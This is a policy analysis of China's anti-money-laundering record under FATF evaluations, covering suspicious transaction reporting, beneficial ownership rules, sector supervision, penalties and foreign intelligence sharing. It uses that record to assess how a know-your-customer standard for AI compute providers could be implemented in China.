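| Year | Suspicious transaction reports | Key reports | Institutions that filed any report |
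|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 29.7 million | 4,800 | not given |
| 2013 | 24.5 million | 4,854 | not given |
| 2014 | 17.7 million | 4,940 | not given |
| 2015 | 11.2 million | 5,893 | 888 |
| 2016 | 5.4 million | 8,504 | 1,128 |

The total fell by more than 80 per cent in four years, and much of the fall was intended. Since 2012 the PBC and CAMLMAC had been working with institutions to reduce defensive reporting, where a bank reports anything faintly unusual so that nobody can blame it later. The rise in key reports fits this explanation, and the assessors considered key reports generally good. However, they thought 5.4 million reports was modest for a financial sector as large as China's, and suspected that confusing criteria and the high bar for reporting had contributed to the fall. If they were right, some real suspicions also went unreported, though the totals don't show how much of the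 fall this explains.

In 2016 roughly one in five institutions filed any reports (about 1,130 of some 5,740), including 903 of 4,330 banks. Many Chinese banks are small and rural, and some may have had little to report. But a drive against poor reports does not explain why the other four-fifths of institutions filed nothing. The number of filers was rising while the total number of reports fell, and it reached 1,364 in 2017, so the drive may even have led more institutions to file.

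The reports also started few investigations. In 2016 the financial intelligence unit sent the police and other authorities 2,700 cases on its own initiative, and only 371 of these led or contributed to a criminal investigation. It also answered 4,320 requests from investigators, and the authorities counted every answer as a contribution to an investigation. That count is generous, but the figures suggest that investigators used the unit mainly to look up people they already suspected. CAMLMAC usually passed on a case unprompted only when it had a clear indication of a specific crime. Half the cases the unit sent on its own initiative concerned offences against financial order, such as illegal deposit-taking, and only 2 per cent concerned corruption and bribery.

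### Why the law got a better mark than the banks

FATF rated China's law on customer due diligence partially compliant in the first evaluation. By 2018 the PBC had filled most of the gaps by issuing notices, including two of the most important in 2017 and 2018. The remaining gaps were fairly narrow. The law did not explicitly require institutions to identify a company's ultimate owner, as opposed to the person who controlled it, and there were exceptions for some life insurance policies and small online payments. FATF therefore raised the rating to largely compliant. It gave the law on suspicious transaction reports the same rating. Its main objection was that an old rule for payment companies, which the PBC had never repealed, set a higher threshold of suspicion and allowed ten days to report.

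A central bank can complete its rulebook by publishing a notice, but banks then have to change their software, retrain staff and recheck their existing customers. Some of the rules that earned China the better mark were too recent for banks to have done this.

Businesses outside finance also lowered China's rating for preventive measures, because they took almost none. Five of them filed a total of six suspicious transaction reports between January 2017 and mid-2018. FATF called financial institutions "moderately effective" at reporting suspicious transactions and applying enhanced checks, but found their customer due diligence generally ineffective, mostly because they failed to identify the owners of corporate customers.

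### Records held by foreign branches

According to PBC statistics, nearly 50 Chinese financial groups a year had trouble obtaining information held by their own foreign branches and subsidiaries. Some blamed data protection laws in the host countries. Most said they solved the problem by sending staff to look at the files on site, but some did nothing. The groups did not seem to take other precautions in these cases, and they did not tell the Chinese supervisors.

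A compute provider with data centres in several countries could face the same difficulty. The head office might know how many chips each foreign subsidiary had rented out, but not to whom, so a customer who spread a training run across those subsidiaries would be hard to spot. A national authority could not report on such a customer to a foreign counterpart if the provider could not assemble the records.

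### The 2025 rules

The main rules on due diligence dated from 2007. Chinese regulators issued a replacement in January 2022 that was due to take effect that March (law firm CMS, 2022), but the PBC postponed it about a week beforehand. The PBC and two other regulators issued another version on 31 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and repealed both earlier sets. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), one of its aims was to address FATF's assessment of China. The timing fits, since a machine-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *China issues new asset freezing rules under anti money laundering law* (2026) dates the start of the new evaluation to November 2025.

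On paper, the 2025 rules address many of the failings that the assessors found. A bank must now understand the purpose of every business relationship and, for higher-risk customers, where the money comes from and what it is for. It must match its checks to the risk and may not use measures that are clearly disproportionate. For a risky customer, it can take steps such as visiting the premises, requiring senior management approval or limiting the size and frequency of transactions. It must review its highest-risk customers at least once a year. Throughout the relationship, it must check that transactions fit what it knows about the customer's identity, business needs and funds. Payment companies are subject to the same rules, so they must also make this check.

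The rules also require institutions to report certain findings from due diligence, such as a customer's refusal to show valid identification or a reasonable suspicion that the relationship has a criminal purpose. Institutions must keep records for at least ten years, up from five. If a foreign country's law prevents a branch from applying the Chinese rules, the parent must take other measures against the risk and inform the PBC. A PBC order that took effect in December 2025 extended the reporting rules to online small-loan companies, and separate PBC rules on identifying corporate owners followed in January 2026.

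Some of the changes lighten the burden on banks. The threshold for due diligence on one-off services, such as cash remittances and currency exchange, has risen from 10,000 yuan, which was stricter than FATF required, to 50,000 yuan. *Draft rules to buttress clean funds law* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the draft eased requirements for low-risk customers and added more targeted ones for high-risk customers. FATF calls this a risk-based approach, and it could free staff to focus on high-risk customers.

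China's criteria for low-risk customers would fit a compute standard poorly. Banks may take it as a sign of low risk that a customer is a Party or government body, a military unit of regimental level or above, or a listed company. They can monitor a low-risk customer's account less closely and review it less often, but they must still verify who the customer is, and they may not use lighter checks if they suspect a crime. The new rules still require no special checks on China's own senior officials. A bank may have good reason to think that an army unit is unlikely to launder money, but the same unit might be among the computing customers that foreign governments most want to know about.

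Banks had six months, until the middle of 2026, to bring their higher-risk existing customers up to the new standard, and they have two years for the rest. A team that visited in June 2026 would have found many banks still reviewing their existing customers.

Recent figures from the People's Bank of China (PBC) continue the earlier trend. According to its annual anti-money-laundering report, *中国反洗钱报告2024*, the PBC received 3.74 million suspicious transaction reports in 2024, about 30 per cent fewer than in 2016. Its branches handled 11,669 key reports, compared with 8,504 that institutions filed in 2016, though the two counts may not be quite comparable. The branches passed 6,327 leads to investigators. The PBC also described more feedback to banks, including collections of model reports and a pilot to improve the monitoring software of small and medium-sized banks. This is a sensible response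 to the assessors' request for more guidance and feedback. But the PBC did not give the number of institutions that filed reports or the share of leads that resulted in an investigation, which would best show whether banks' judgement has improved.

### Identifying a compute customer and judging a training run

The Chinese system seems better at checking a customer's identity than at judging what the customer is doing. FATF did not draw this contrast. It said that institutions carried out both identity checks and continuing due diligence with limited effectiveness, and it rated reporting no lower. But many of the failures in identity checks had a fairly simple cause, incomplete data, which the PBC was already correcting in 2018. The failures of judgement were harder to fix. Staff and software relied on general warnings from the centre, and many institutions had trouble deciding when an unusual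 transaction was suspicious enough to report.

A Chinese compute provider could therefore probably identify who had signed for an account, at least if that person was a Chinese citizen. Reporting a suspicious training run would be much harder, because the provider would have to decide whether the customer's stated purpose was true, whether the chips were training a model, and whether several accounts belonged to the same developer. Chinese banks struggled with the equivalent questions even though they had more information, since they could see every payment.

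A reporting rule based on totals would depend less on providers' judgement. Chinese financial institutions must report every transaction above a fixed sum, whether or not they suspect anything, and in 2016 they filed 4.94 billion of these large-value reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes a similar duty, a twice-yearly report of each customer's total computing, and Chinese providers could probably carry it out. A government office would still have to judge which totals were training runs and which customers were connected, and the cases that China's financial intelligence unit produced on its own initiative rarely led to an investigation.

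The main reason to expect better monitoring from cloud companies than from banks is that they would have fewer customers to watch. A large bank has to watch millions of accounts, while a cloud company with only a few customers near the threshold could question each one and send engineers to look at what they were building. The banking record may therefore understate how well Chinese providers could monitor private customers. It gives less reason for confidence about government and military customers, since the 2025 rules allow banks to watch them less closely.

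## Finding the real owner of a corporate customer

The failure of Chinese financial institutions to identify the owners of their corporate customers matters more for a customer standard for compute than stolen identity cards do, because almost everyone who rents thousands of chips does so through a company. A provider can confirm within minutes that a company exists, but finding out who owns it can be much harder.

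### Shareholders and beneficial owners

A registered shareholder is the person or company named in a company's records as holding its shares, while a beneficial owner is always a person. The two are usually the same in a small family business. They differ when one company owns another, or when someone holds shares on another person's behalf.

A common test looks for anyone who ultimately holds at least 25 per cent of the shares. Suppose a company wants to rent computing. A holding company owns 40 per cent of it, and three unrelated investors own 20 per cent each. Ms Li owns 60 per cent of the holding company. To find her share of the customer, a provider multiplies the stakes along the chain:

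60% × 40% = 24%

No individual's stake reaches 25 per cent, so a provider that checked only shareholdings would find no beneficial owner. Yet Ms Li has a majority in the holding company and decides how it votes its 40 per cent. Unless the three investors vote together against her, she will usually win.

China's *Measures for the Administration of Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024) therefore go beyond shares, as does the US definition that Egan and Heim borrowed. The Measures also cover anyone who ultimately has at least 25 per cent of the votes or profits, and anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a contract or a close associate. Ms Li should count under the test on votes. If five friends each held 20 per cent in their own names and privately agreed to vote as she told them, nobody would have 25 per cent on paper. She would still be a beneficial owner because she controls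 the company, but someone would have to discover the agreement.

If nobody meets any of these tests, the company names the person who runs it day to day, so it can follow the rules and still name someone who owns none of it.

### Where officials could look in 2018

At the time of the 2018 visit, China had no register of beneficial owners. Officials could try to identify a company's real owner through the company register, banks or police powers, but FATF found serious faults with all three.

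The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) ran a public online company register. The register listed legal shareholders, so it identified a company's real owner only if the owner was also the legal shareholder, and entries didn't show whether this was the case. When the assessors looked up companies, they found that some entries gave only the company's name and a contact person's name and address. SAMR verified entries through random checks. It seemed fairly easy to get around the rules by registering a straw person, someone who lends their name to a company that another person runs.

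Only financial institutions had to ask about beneficial owners, and the duty was very recent. China's own national risk assessment said that most banks did not check ownership. Penalties on financial institutions over beneficial ownership rose from 57 in 2015 to 119 in 2017. Chinese officials attributed most of this rise to new requirements in a People's Bank of China notice, but the bank issued it only in October 2017, less than three months before the year ended. FATF took the increase as a sign that compliance had not improved much and had worsened in some respects.

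Better checking by banks would still have left a gap, because no institution had a record of a company's owner if the company had no account with a Chinese institution. In the example above, the customer's bank might know only what the customer chose to tell it about Ms Li's holding company.

Police could demand documents, but companies had no duty to record their own beneficial owners, so officers did not know whether the information existed or who had it. They also saw little need for it. Regional police told the assessors they found the beneficiary of a front company by following the money, and in their examples the beneficiary seemed to be whoever received the money first. FATF suspected that the police were not looking for owners further back. It also suggested that criminals in China might not need complicated structures, since simple ones were hard enough to trace. The front companies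 in the case files generally had no difficulty getting financial services, though the authorities also described cases in which institutions refused a company for lack of ownership information.

### Nine million companies listed, 28 terminated

The authorities took little visible action against companies whose registrations looked wrong. In 2017 more than nine million companies were on SAMR's list for breaching requirements. About seven million of them had not submitted annual reports, and over one million were listed because nobody could reach them through their registered contact. The authorities terminated 28 companies for false registration.

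Most of the nine million companies had failed to send in a report, and many may have stopped trading, so 28 out of nine million would be a misleading enforcement rate. The million unreachable companies are more worrying, because an abandoned front company would look the same from outside. FATF called such cases red flags and found no evidence that the authorities followed them up. The authorities said they gave priority to prosecuting the people in charge, who face heavier penalties than companies do. The 28 terminations do not include those prosecutions. Under a scheme that 40 agencies coordinated, the authorities had also listed 5,938 companies as "dishonest" for repeated breaches. None was listed for hiding a beneficial owner, because companies had no duty to disclose one.

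FATF rated China low on outcome 5, which covers the transparency of companies and trusts, and non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers the law on company ownership. One reason was that Chinese law allowed nominees, people who hold shares or directorships for someone else, and did not require them to say so. The law also permitted bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, though officials said no one was using them.

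### The 2022 re-rating and the ownership register

FATF wrote in its report that the "relatively most straightforward solution" was to have companies register their beneficial owners directly with a body such as SAMR. The PBC was instead building a database from information that banks collected, which would have carried over the banks' errors. China later chose to have companies file the information themselves and gave banks the job of checking it.

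In November 2022 FATF raised China's rating on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to partially compliant. It cited new laws and regulations that required companies to report their beneficial owners or face penalties. It also found that China still had no measures for bearer shares or nominees and had not assessed the risks of different types of company.

FATF did not examine whether companies were reporting their beneficial owners. They probably reported little, because the detailed filing rules took effect only two years later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The First Ultimate Beneficial Owner (UBO) Filing Rule in China* (2024) describes those rules as the first to require companies to file beneficial ownership information with the Chinese authorities. CMS's *Reminder* notes that China's foreign investment rules already required reporting of an "actual controller", but that is a different concept,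 since a controller can be another company.

The PBC and SAMR issued the filing rules in April 2024, and they took effect on 1 November. Han Kun presents them as a response to FATF's 2019 criticism. The PBC also gave domestic reasons in an explanatory note, saying that the filings would help prevent shell companies, false capital contributions and layered shareholdings, and help combat telecom fraud and corruption.

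Companies, partnerships and the Chinese branches of foreign companies must all report their beneficial owners. For each owner, they provide a name, sex, nationality, date of birth, address, contact details and identity document, along with the type and size of the interest. New companies file when they register, and all companies must report changes within 30 days. Existing companies had until 1 November 2025 to file, more than six and a half years after FATF's plenary adopted its criticism.

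Sole traders do not have to file beneficial ownership information. A company with registered capital of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) is also exempt if all its shareholders are individuals and it promises that nobody else controls it or profits from it. This spares small businesses some paperwork, but a front company could make a false promise. Registered capital is a poor measure of how much computing a company might rent, because a company can spend far more than its shareholders put in.

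The ownership register is closed to the public. Government bodies can obtain information from the PBC when their duties require it, and financial institutions and covered non-financial businesses can query the register for their anti-money-laundering checks. Everyone who receives the data must keep it confidential. Open Ownership's country page *China* (2025), part of an international survey of such registers, lists China's as live and covering the whole economy, but with no structured data available to the public. Outside researchers therefore cannot search it for companies the way the assessors searched the company register in 2018.

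Penalties for bad filings are light. The ordinary registration rules apply to a company that does not file. If a filing is inaccurate, the PBC orders the company to correct it and can fine it up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) if it refuses. That fine would be negligible to someone hiding behind a computing contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

It is unclear how many companies have filed. The People's Bank of China reported that in 2024 SAMR was regularly passing filings to it and that 34 telephone helplines were answering companies' questions, but it gave no filing rate. Shaohe Law Firm's *Only One Week Left to Complete Ultimate Beneficial Owner (UBO) Filing* (2025) describes regulators and banks in various regions publishing urgent notices shortly before the November deadline. The notices suggest many companies had still not filed, though officials might well send reminders before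 any deadline.

No one appears to have published an independent test of the register's accuracy. SAMR requires legal representatives, shareholders and beneficial owners to register under their real names, which should make it harder to use a stolen identity but doesn't stop a straw person who is willing to use their own.

### Banks as a check on the register

Since 20 January 2026, banks and other financial institutions have had to check their own findings about who owns a customer against the register. The PBC's *Measures for Identifying the Beneficial Owners of Customers of Financial Institutions* (2025) require them to work out the owner from evidence such as shareholder lists, articles of association and partnership agreements, rather than simply copy the name from the register or leave the judgement to software.

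If a bank's findings differ from the company's ownership filing on something important, such as a missing owner or a wrong nationality, and the bank has good reason to think the filing is wrong, it must report the discrepancy within 30 working days. It can open or keep the account in the meantime if it has the risk under control. Fines for poor ownership checks go up to 200,000 yuan, or two million in serious cases. The People's Bank of China may reduce a penalty for a bank that consistently sends useful discrepancy reports.

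This is probably a better arrangement than the database the PBC was planning in 2018. To hide its owner, a company would now have to give false information to both the register and its bank, although it could still give both the same false name.

The 2025 rules also deal with nominees, one of the gaps FATF left open in 2022. Banks must take extra steps when they find shares held for someone else, control through contracts, companies that own one another, or offshore shareholdings they cannot verify. They can ask for the nominee agreement, visit the company, watch its payments more closely or lower the ownership threshold to 10 per cent. At that threshold, a bank would identify Ms Li, who holds 24 per cent, but it would also record her five friends as owners in their own right. The rules help once a bank suspects a nominee, but nominees can still stay silent if they are not asked.

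For existing corporate customers, banks have the same six-month and two-year transition periods as under the due diligence rules, but they can wait to deal with dormant accounts until the customer wants to use them again.

### State-owned companies

China's national risk assessment classed state-owned companies as low risk. Officials told FATF's assessors that the state does not set up such companies to commit crimes, whereas a private founder might. FATF replied that people were misusing existing state-owned companies for crime and money laundering, which it considered a major risk. It also found the classification hard to reconcile with the government's campaign against corruption in those companies.

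The new rules still treat state-owned companies more lightly. Under the 2024 filing rules, a company that the state wholly owns or controls names its legal representative, the officer who acts for it in law, as its beneficial owner. The 2025 rules let banks do the same. If the state has only a minority stake, a bank does not have to look for a person behind it. Banks can skip the ownership check for Party bodies, government departments, military bodies and public institutions, a category that includes many Chinese universities and research institutes. Banks lose these options if they see warning signs, such as an unexplained change of control.

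No individual owns a quarter of a state-owned company, so a rule that requires companies to name a person will usually produce an official's name. That name is of little use in a standard for identifying compute customers. A foreign government would want to know which ministry, local government or military body directed the company, and the company does not have to disclose that in its filing.

### A shell company rents computing

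Suppose an AI developer wants to rent 10,000 chips in China without revealing its name. It asks Mr Zhao to register a company with five million yuan of capital and himself as the only shareholder. Under a private contract, the developer pays the company's bills and tells Mr Zhao what to do. The company then rents the chips from a Chinese compute provider.

In 2018 the provider could have looked up the company in the register and found Mr Zhao, but nothing there would have identified the developer. The company's bank might have asked who its beneficial owner was, but Mr Zhao could have named himself, and the provider had no access to the bank's records.

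The provider would see much the same today. It can read the public company register but cannot query the ownership register, which is open only to government bodies and businesses with anti-money-laundering duties. The 2025 due diligence rules apply to banks, securities firms, insurers, payment companies and other financial businesses, not to cloud or data-centre operators. China could change the rules to give compute providers access, but they might still find no filing for this company, because it is small enough to claim the exemption if Mr Zhao falsely promises that nobody else controls it.

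Under a compute customer standard, the provider could do better by questioning the customer. A company with five million yuan of capital and no history in AI would struggle to explain a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. The provider would also deal with the engineers using the cluster, who would presumably work for the developer.

The company's bank may have an even better view, since it would see money arrive from the developer and leave for the provider. If the bank concluded that the developer's owners controlled the company, it could correct its own records and report that the company had not filed properly. It would have to keep what it learned confidential, so the PBC could know who was behind the training run while the provider still thought it was dealing with Mr Zhao.

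A foreign authority could have found Mr Zhao's name in the public register in 2018. If it had asked who the beneficial owner was, Chinese law would have let the PBC share only what the financial intelligence unit already held, not information the unit would first have to request from a bank. FATF called this a legal impediment. The ownership register should reduce this problem, because the PBC now holds the ownership details that companies have filed.

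The filing rules give foreign authorities no direct access to the register, however, so they still have to ask and wait. If Mr Zhao's company had claimed the exemption, the register might not list an owner. If the company had filed a false name, an honest reply could still be wrong. To learn who the developer was, the foreign authority would need the PBC either to pass on what the bank had found or to investigate the company.

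## Supervising businesses outside banking, and the penalties for failure

Chinese banks have had anti-money-laundering duties since 2003 and have an experienced supervisor, the People's Bank of China (PBC). At the end of 2017 the PBC had 5,366 examination staff for this work, about one for each institution it supervised. Compute providers would start with no such supervisor, and most have probably never had to look for a customer's real owner. Payment companies, online lenders and estate agents were once in the same position, so their record is probably a better guide than the banks' to the first years of a compute customer standard.

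Estate agents are an imperfect guide to cloud companies. China has about 130,000 estate agencies, while a handful of companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the state telecom carriers, supply most of its cloud computing, and they already need licences. FATF's findings suggest that having few companies to supervise helps, but a licence helps less unless the body that issues it also supervises the customer checks.

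### How China adds a sector to the rules

Under the Anti-Money Laundering Law in force in 2018, the PBC could extend customer checks to a new sector only by acting with the department responsible for it, such as the housing ministry for estate agents, the justice ministry for lawyers and the finance ministry for accountants. By the time of FATF's 2018 visit, the PBC and these departments had been discussing this for more than ten years.

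The PBC's notice to covered non-financial businesses came into force on 26 July 2018, the day before the assessors' visit ended. The assessors did not accept that it had legal effect, because the authorities could not show that the other departments had helped to prepare it. They did accept it for precious-metal trading venues, because the PBC regulates those itself and did not need another department's agreement.

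The other departments seem to have had little interest in the work. When the assessors met them, the PBC answered most of the questions about plans for supervision. Some businesses had no department to consult. The national risk assessment said that China had no company service providers, the firms that set up and run companies for others, but the assessors interviewed several during their visit.

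Between May 2017 and June 2018, the PBC and the ministries made 53 supervisory visits to estate agents, law firms, accountants, notaries and dealers in precious stones. They made another 105 to other firms, mostly tax firms and pawnbrokers, which the July notice then did not cover. The visits were mainly to explain duties the firms might have later. Officials still told the firms to "commence AML work", though the assessors could not see how officials could have enforced this. The PBC also reported risk assessments of 11 institutions. FATF concluded that none of this amounted to supervision.

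This helps explain why these sectors filed only six suspicious transaction reports in the 18 months before the visit. Some firms that had filed none thought they should send any future report to their industry association and the police, so the financial intelligence unit would not have received it.

Caixin Global's *China needs to fight nonfinancial money laundering, global body finds* (2019) quoted FATF's conclusion that the PBC had "little to no understanding" of the risks in these businesses. Elsewhere in the evaluation, FATF said the authorities had a reasonably good understanding of whole sectors but had not assessed individual businesses. A future compute supervisor could similarly know that people can misuse large training runs but not know which providers have weak checks.

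### Why payment companies did better than online lenders

The table compares five sectors using FATF's figures. An inspection checks whether a firm carries out its duties, while a visit is lighter and does not normally lead to orders.

| Sector | Firms | Main regulator | Anti-money-laundering supervision before the 2018 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | about 4,500 | Banking regulator | 431 inspections and 1,495 visits in 2017 |
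| Payment companies | 247 | PBC | 12 inspections and 41 visits in 2017 |
| Online lenders | 2,057 platforms | Local governments | No inspections |
| Estate agencies | about 130,000 | Housing ministry | A share of the 53 visits |
| Law firms | 26,200 | Justice ministry | A share of the 53 visits |

Licensing alone did not get China's lawyers to guard against money laundering. They need a clean criminal record to practise, and the authorities disqualify 20 to 30 a year for crimes. But the justice ministry was not checking whether lawyers looked into their clients' money, and FATF found that the lawyers took no effective measures against laundering.

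Payment companies are probably the closest match for large cloud providers. They are fairly few, they offer a digital service, and they often never meet their customers. The PBC licenses payment companies and supervises their customer checks. Licences last five years, and by July 2018 the PBC had declined to renew 16 for serious violations and revoked six.

The PBC set licensing rules for payment companies in 2010 and specific anti-money-laundering rules in 2012. In 2015 it still rated 173 of 269 companies as high risk, but by 2017 this had fallen to 39 of 242. The fall suggests that a supervisor with authority over a small sector can get companies to introduce controls quickly. It is weaker evidence that the controls caught anyone, because the PBC based its ratings largely on what institutions reported about themselves, and payment companies still filed less than 5 per cent of suspicious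 transaction reports, although they were rated high risk in the national risk assessment.

Responsibility for online lenders was much more divided. In 2015 the PBC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the police ministry and other departments issued joint guidance that made the PBC the sector's anti-money-laundering supervisor. But the Anti-Money Laundering Law did not cover online lenders, local governments controlled who could enter the business, and the banking regulator wrote the general rules. Three years later the PBC had not inspected any online lender. The lenders had filed no suspicious transaction reports, although outstanding loans on their platforms had reached 1.2 trillion yuan in the third quarter of 2017.

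FATF raised China's rating in September 2020 because new rules had put the lenders under PBC supervision. The authorities had also written guidance for online lenders, estate agents, precious-metal dealers and accountants, though FATF noted that lawyers and notaries still had none. Two months later the banking regulator announced that the last peer-to-peer platforms, which matched individual lenders with borrowers, had closed after a long government campaign against the business. FATF therefore cannot test in its next evaluation whether the PBC would have supervised them well. Online lending continues in other forms, and the PBC's reporting rules have covered online small-loan companies since December 2025.

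### Small fines and expensive orders

When PBC inspectors find a failure, they order the institution to correct it and also impose a fine. The fines grew quickly in the years before the evaluation:

| Year | Institutions fined | Individuals fined | Total fines (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 58 | 32 | 13.1 |
| 2013 | 102 | 168 | 21.5 |
| 2014 | 122 | 147 | 27.4 |
| 2015 | 117 | 173 | 26.9 |
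| 2016 | 154 | 483 | 49.6 |
| 2017 | 255 | 695 | 107.4 |

Fines averaged about 41 million yuan a year (roughly $6 million), which FATF judged not effective, dissuasive or proportionate for a financial sector of China's size. Total fines rose eightfold over the period, but even the 2017 total was small. The largest penalty in 2016 and 2017 was 7.9 million yuan, imposed on China's largest bank for failings at 26 locations. No financial institution lost its licence for breaking the Anti-Money Laundering Law in the five years before the visit, so the 22 payment companies that lost theirs must have lost them for other reasons.

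China's anti-money-laundering law capped fines at 500,000 yuan for a violation, or five million if the violation led to money laundering. Inspectors could add violations together, but they had to find more of them to justify a large fine. Other Chinese regulators fined more heavily under their own laws. In 2016 the securities regulator imposed penalties of 240 million yuan on four institutions, almost as much as the PBC's total for all six years. Those penalties may have had little to do with money laundering, but they suggest that the PBC's fines were low partly because of the legal caps.

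The PBC's orders to correct failures cost institutions far more than its fines. FATF reports that the 22 largest institutions had spent more than 10 billion yuan since 2015 on staff, systems and training as a direct result of PBC orders. PBC fines on all institutions came to 184 million yuan from 2015 to 2017, less than a fiftieth of that. FATF does not give a source for the spending figure, which presumably came from the Chinese authorities, who had an interest in crediting the PBC. Foreign regulators were also penalising the overseas branches of Chinese banks, so the banks had other reasons to spend. Even if PBC orders accounted for only a tenth of the money, they would have cost institutions several times as much as the fines.

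It is harder to tell what the spending achieved. FATF's view that compliance had barely improved rested partly on rising penalties, which could also mean that inspectors were getting better at finding failures, as the Chinese authorities claimed. FATF also said that inspections fell from 1,173 in 2012 to 1,046 in 2017, but elsewhere it reports 605 inspections for 2017 and gives 1,046 as the number of high-risk institutions that year. The figures for 2015 to 2017 are more consistent. Bank inspections rose from 365 to 431, while the number of banks the PBC rated high risk rose faster, from 718 to 900.

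### Supervision and penalties since 2018

China introduced a new benchmark for anti-money-laundering penalties in 2019, but FATF still rates China partially compliant on penalties. In the 2022 follow-up report, FATF still found that sanctions were not dissuasive enough and that the rules left out some sectors. China also remained non-compliant with the three Recommendations on non-financial businesses (22, 23 and 28).

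The PBC has since shown that it can impose very large penalties. In July 2023 it fined Tenpay, Tencent's payment company, and confiscated some of its income, for a total of nearly three billion yuan. That is about 12 times all the anti-money-laundering fines the PBC imposed from 2012 to 2017. Tenpay's breaches included failing to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, but it had also broken payment rules, so only part of the sum was a penalty for poor customer checks.

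The revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, in force since January 2025, settles some of the old argument about who has to comply. It names property developers and estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, and accountants, lawyers and notaries when they handle certain transactions for clients. The PBC and the relevant departments can jointly add other businesses. The law gives each sector's own department the main role in supervising these businesses, including inspecting them and fining them up to 500,000 yuan. FATF had suggested that China consider reducing the departments to a supporting role because they knew so little about money laundering.

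The PBC has moved faster where it regulates the business itself. Since August 2025, its rules have required dealers in precious metals and stones to identify customers who pay 100,000 yuan or more in cash and to report those payments. GMT8 Press' *Central Bank* (2026) reports that a PBC meeting in January 2026 listed better supervision of "certain non-financial institutions" among the year's tasks, so the PBC evidently considered the work unfinished.

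### Who would supervise compute providers

MIIT would be the natural supervisor for a compute customer standard in China, because data-centre and cloud operators need telecom licences from it or its provincial offices. It could make customer checks a condition of the licence, as the PBC can with payment companies. It has less experience with these checks than the PBC, and would need to learn from it how to trace owners and inspect customer files.

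Other departments would also claim a role. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates generative AI services, and the ministries of public and state security would want to know who was training large models. If each of them had to approve the rules, the compute reporting standard could stall as the one for estate agents did, a delay that the joint conference coordinating anti-money-laundering policy did not prevent. And if provincial offices supervised smaller data centres while MIIT supervised only the national companies, a customer could look for the province with the weakest checks.

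Even so, a delay of ten years seems unlikely. The government cares more about advanced computing than about estate agents' paperwork, and there are few large providers to supervise. Some also have relevant experience. Tencent, for example, runs one of the country's largest clouds as well as Tenpay, so it already has staff and software for checking customers, and the 2023 penalty gave it a strong reason to take the checks seriously. If MIIT had clear authority and issued rules within about two years, inspections could be routine two or three years after that, judging by the payment companies' record.

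Early enforcement of compute reporting would probably look weak, with officials first visiting providers to explain the rules and providers filing few reports. Foreign governments should not treat this alone as a sign of bad faith, since American regulators left their own bank reporting rules unenforced for 13 years. But foreign governments should not accept visits as proof of supervision either. Fifty-three visits made no difference to 130,000 estate agencies. The same number could cover every large cloud provider in China several times, and could make a difference if inspectors opened customer files and checked them against usage records.

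The orders that followed inspections would be much better evidence of how seriously China took the standard than the size of the fines. They would be especially useful evidence if they made a provider identify the owners behind existing contracts or stop serving a customer who refused to name them. Enforcement would be hardest at the state telecom carriers, because one part of the state would be inspecting another. The PBC did fine China's largest bank, which is state-owned, but the fine was too small to show that the PBC was willing to hurt a state company.

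## Exchange of financial intelligence with foreign governments

Even if Chinese compute providers kept perfect customer records, foreign governments would learn only what the Chinese authorities passed on. In finance, CAMLMAC, the central part of China's financial intelligence unit, is responsible for passing on information. It had 103 employees in mid-2017. According to FATF, CAMLMAC received 1,244 requests for information from abroad between 2012 and 2016 and sent 34 requests of its own.

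A unit like CAMLMAC can answer foreign requests, make its own, or volunteer information. It shares intelligence, which can guide investigators but usually cannot serve as evidence in court. Prosecutors who need bank records for a trial, or want an account frozen, have to request mutual legal assistance, a more formal process that runs through ministries and courts.

### How CAMLMAC handles a request

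Suppose Belgium's financial intelligence unit sees an Antwerp company sending large sums to a company account in Shenzhen and wants to know who is behind the account. It would ask its Chinese counterpart, CAMLMAC, which exchanges information only with units that have signed a formal agreement with it. CAMLMAC had 52 such agreements at the time of the evaluation. Belgium's unit must have signed one, since it received 77 replies from CAMLMAC between 2012 and 2016.

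The request travels over CAMLMAC's transmission system, or by email, letter or fax. Staff decide how urgent it is, considering any link to terrorism or to a case already under investigation. They then search CAMLMAC's database, which holds all the suspicious transaction and large-value reports that Chinese institutions file. Banks must report a company's foreign-currency transfers once they reach $200,000 in a day, so the database should include large payments from Antwerp.

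CAMLMAC's database probably would not include smaller payments or the documents a customer supplied when opening an account. CAMLMAC could ask a bank to complete or correct a report, but to get anything more it had to transfer the case to the PBC's Anti-Money Laundering Bureau or a provincial branch, which could demand records. In principle, CAMLMAC could obtain extra material for a foreign financial intelligence unit case by case, but some countries told the assessors that in practice they received only what was already in the database.

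The PBC's Shenzhen branch might have investigated the same account. In 2018 each branch kept its working files in a separate database that CAMLMAC could not access, so the reply to Belgium could have left out the most useful information China had. The shared platform that FATF welcomed in 2020 should make replies more complete.

CAMLMAC, China's financial intelligence unit, requires foreign units to keep its answers confidential, and it can refuse to share information with a unit that cannot do so. If Belgian prosecutors, for example, later want the bank records for a trial, they have to make a separate request for legal assistance.

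In 2016 CAMLMAC took an average of six to eight working days to answer urgent requests and about two months to answer the rest. Foreign units reported average waits of one to four months for non-urgent replies, though countries in the Asia-Pacific region got faster answers. Questions about company ownership could take longer, because the information was hard to find. In the two ownership cases that China showed the assessors, replies took two to five months. China chose these examples, so its slowest replies presumably took longer.

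Foreign financial intelligence units disagreed about how useful China's replies were. Hong Kong, Macau and some Asia-Pacific countries were satisfied with the cooperation. Others called it formalistic, and said that some requests went unanswered and some answers lacked substance. FATF did not say how many units held each view, so it is hard to know which experience was typical.

### Requests received and answered

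| Year | Requests received | Replies provided | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 187 | 182 | 7 |
| 2013 | 202 | 151 | 6 |
| 2014 | 175 | 132 | 9 |
| 2015 | 313 | 164 | 4 |
| 2016 | 367 | 312 | 8 |
| Total | 1,244 | 941 | 34 |

The number of replies CAMLMAC sent was 76 per cent of the number of requests it received, but these figures are too rough to show what share of requests it answered. A reply to a December request could fall into the next year's count, and one reply could cover several requests. FATF treated the gap between requests and replies as a concern in its chapter on international cooperation, but elsewhere in the evaluation it credited CAMLMAC with assisting on all 1,244 requests.

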